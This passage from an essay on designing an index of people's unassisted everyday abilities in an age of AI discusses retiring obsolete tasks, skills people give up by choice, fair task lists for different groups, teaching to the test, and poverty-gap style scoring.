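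### Obsolete tasks

Merck Manuals gives writing cheques as an example of managing money on Lawton and Brody's scale, but many people no longer need to write them. Any list of tasks will go out of date like this, and critics could reasonably object that an index of unassisted ability would end up measuring skills people used to need.

The organisers should therefore drop a task when people no longer need it done, not merely because a machine can do it. Borrowers still need to know what a loan will cost, even if an AI system does the calculation. If a new law made lenders show the full cost of every loan in the same simple form, a person who couldn't calculate it would lose less, and the organisers could give the task a lower weight or drop it.

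Calculators are the usual example of a machine that made a skill obsolete without harm. People who stopped doing long division still had to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can increasingly do both the arithmetic and this reasoning. So if a test of calculation becomes outdated, its replacement should test whether people can tell when a calculation answers the wrong question. The organisers could run the old and new tests in the same round to keep the results comparable.

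### Skills that people give up willingly

Some people are glad to stop doing a task, and an index shouldn't treat their choice as a misfortune. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* considers a similar problem in poverty measurement, where some malnourished people are fasting by choice. The chapter suggests allowing for the expected number of such people when setting the second cutoff. If the index counts only people who fall short on at least two tasks, someone who chooses to stop finding her own way but falls short on nothing else isn't counted. This is a rough fix, because the cutoff also excludes people who lost one skill against their will and includes people who willingly gave up two.

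But someone who is fasting can eat today if she changes her mind, whereas someone who chose to stop writing letters may be unable to write a good one tomorrow. How much this matters depends on how long she would take to regain the skill. If she needs an afternoon, she is in much the same position as the person fasting. If she needs 500 hours, she has largely lost the option. An index should record that she lacks the skill in either case, and the survey could ask whether she would want it back.

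### Groups with different needs

People need to do different things in their daily lives, so a list of tasks that suits one person will measure others' ability poorly. A homeowner has no landlord to complain to, a farmer may live far from any street signs, and someone with a chronic illness may have to judge health claims every week. The choice of tasks can also change which groups appear worst off. In Alkire and Foster's American data, Hispanic people made up 37.5 per cent of those below the income poverty line, but 46.6 per cent of those who fell short on at least two of income, health, health insurance and schooling. African-Americans made up 20 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. An index made up mostly of formal letters in English could similarly make recent immigrants look less able to run their own lives than they are.

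Separate task lists for each group would be fairer but would rule out comparisons between groups. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same few core tasks, adapt the details to each group, and add extra tasks for some groups. A homeowner could write to a builder instead of a landlord, as long as markers judged the two letters equally difficult to write. The organisers would report scores on the extra tasks separately, so that a farmer's skill at crossing open country didn't affect his comparison with a city-dweller.

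### Training for the test

If a government sets a target for the index, schools and training schemes will start preparing people for it. Some of this preparation would be welcome, because a person who practises formal letters for a test learns to write them. It becomes a problem when people learn something useful only in the test, such as a memorised complaint about a leaking roof. The FAA found pilots' familiar simulator exercises unreliable for a similar reason.

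The organisers could draw disputes from a large secret pool and test only a sample of people, without publishing results for individual schools. Nobody would then gain much by drilling a particular class, but a town couldn't learn from the index how its own residents were doing.

The choice of rule also affects whom a government would help. If it wants fewer people below 0.5, the cheapest method is to raise those at 0.48 to 0.50. Raising someone from 0.1 to 0.4 would do nothing for the target, although it might make a much greater difference to her. Alkire and Foster's adjusted poverty gap deals with this by measuring how far below the threshold a person is, as a share of the threshold. Raising someone from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts her gap from 0.8 to 0.2, while the person at 0.48 starts with a gap of only 0.04. Unlike counting the people below the threshold, this measure needs scores with a meaningful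 unit, so the markers would have to show that an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 is as large as one from 0.3 to 0.4.
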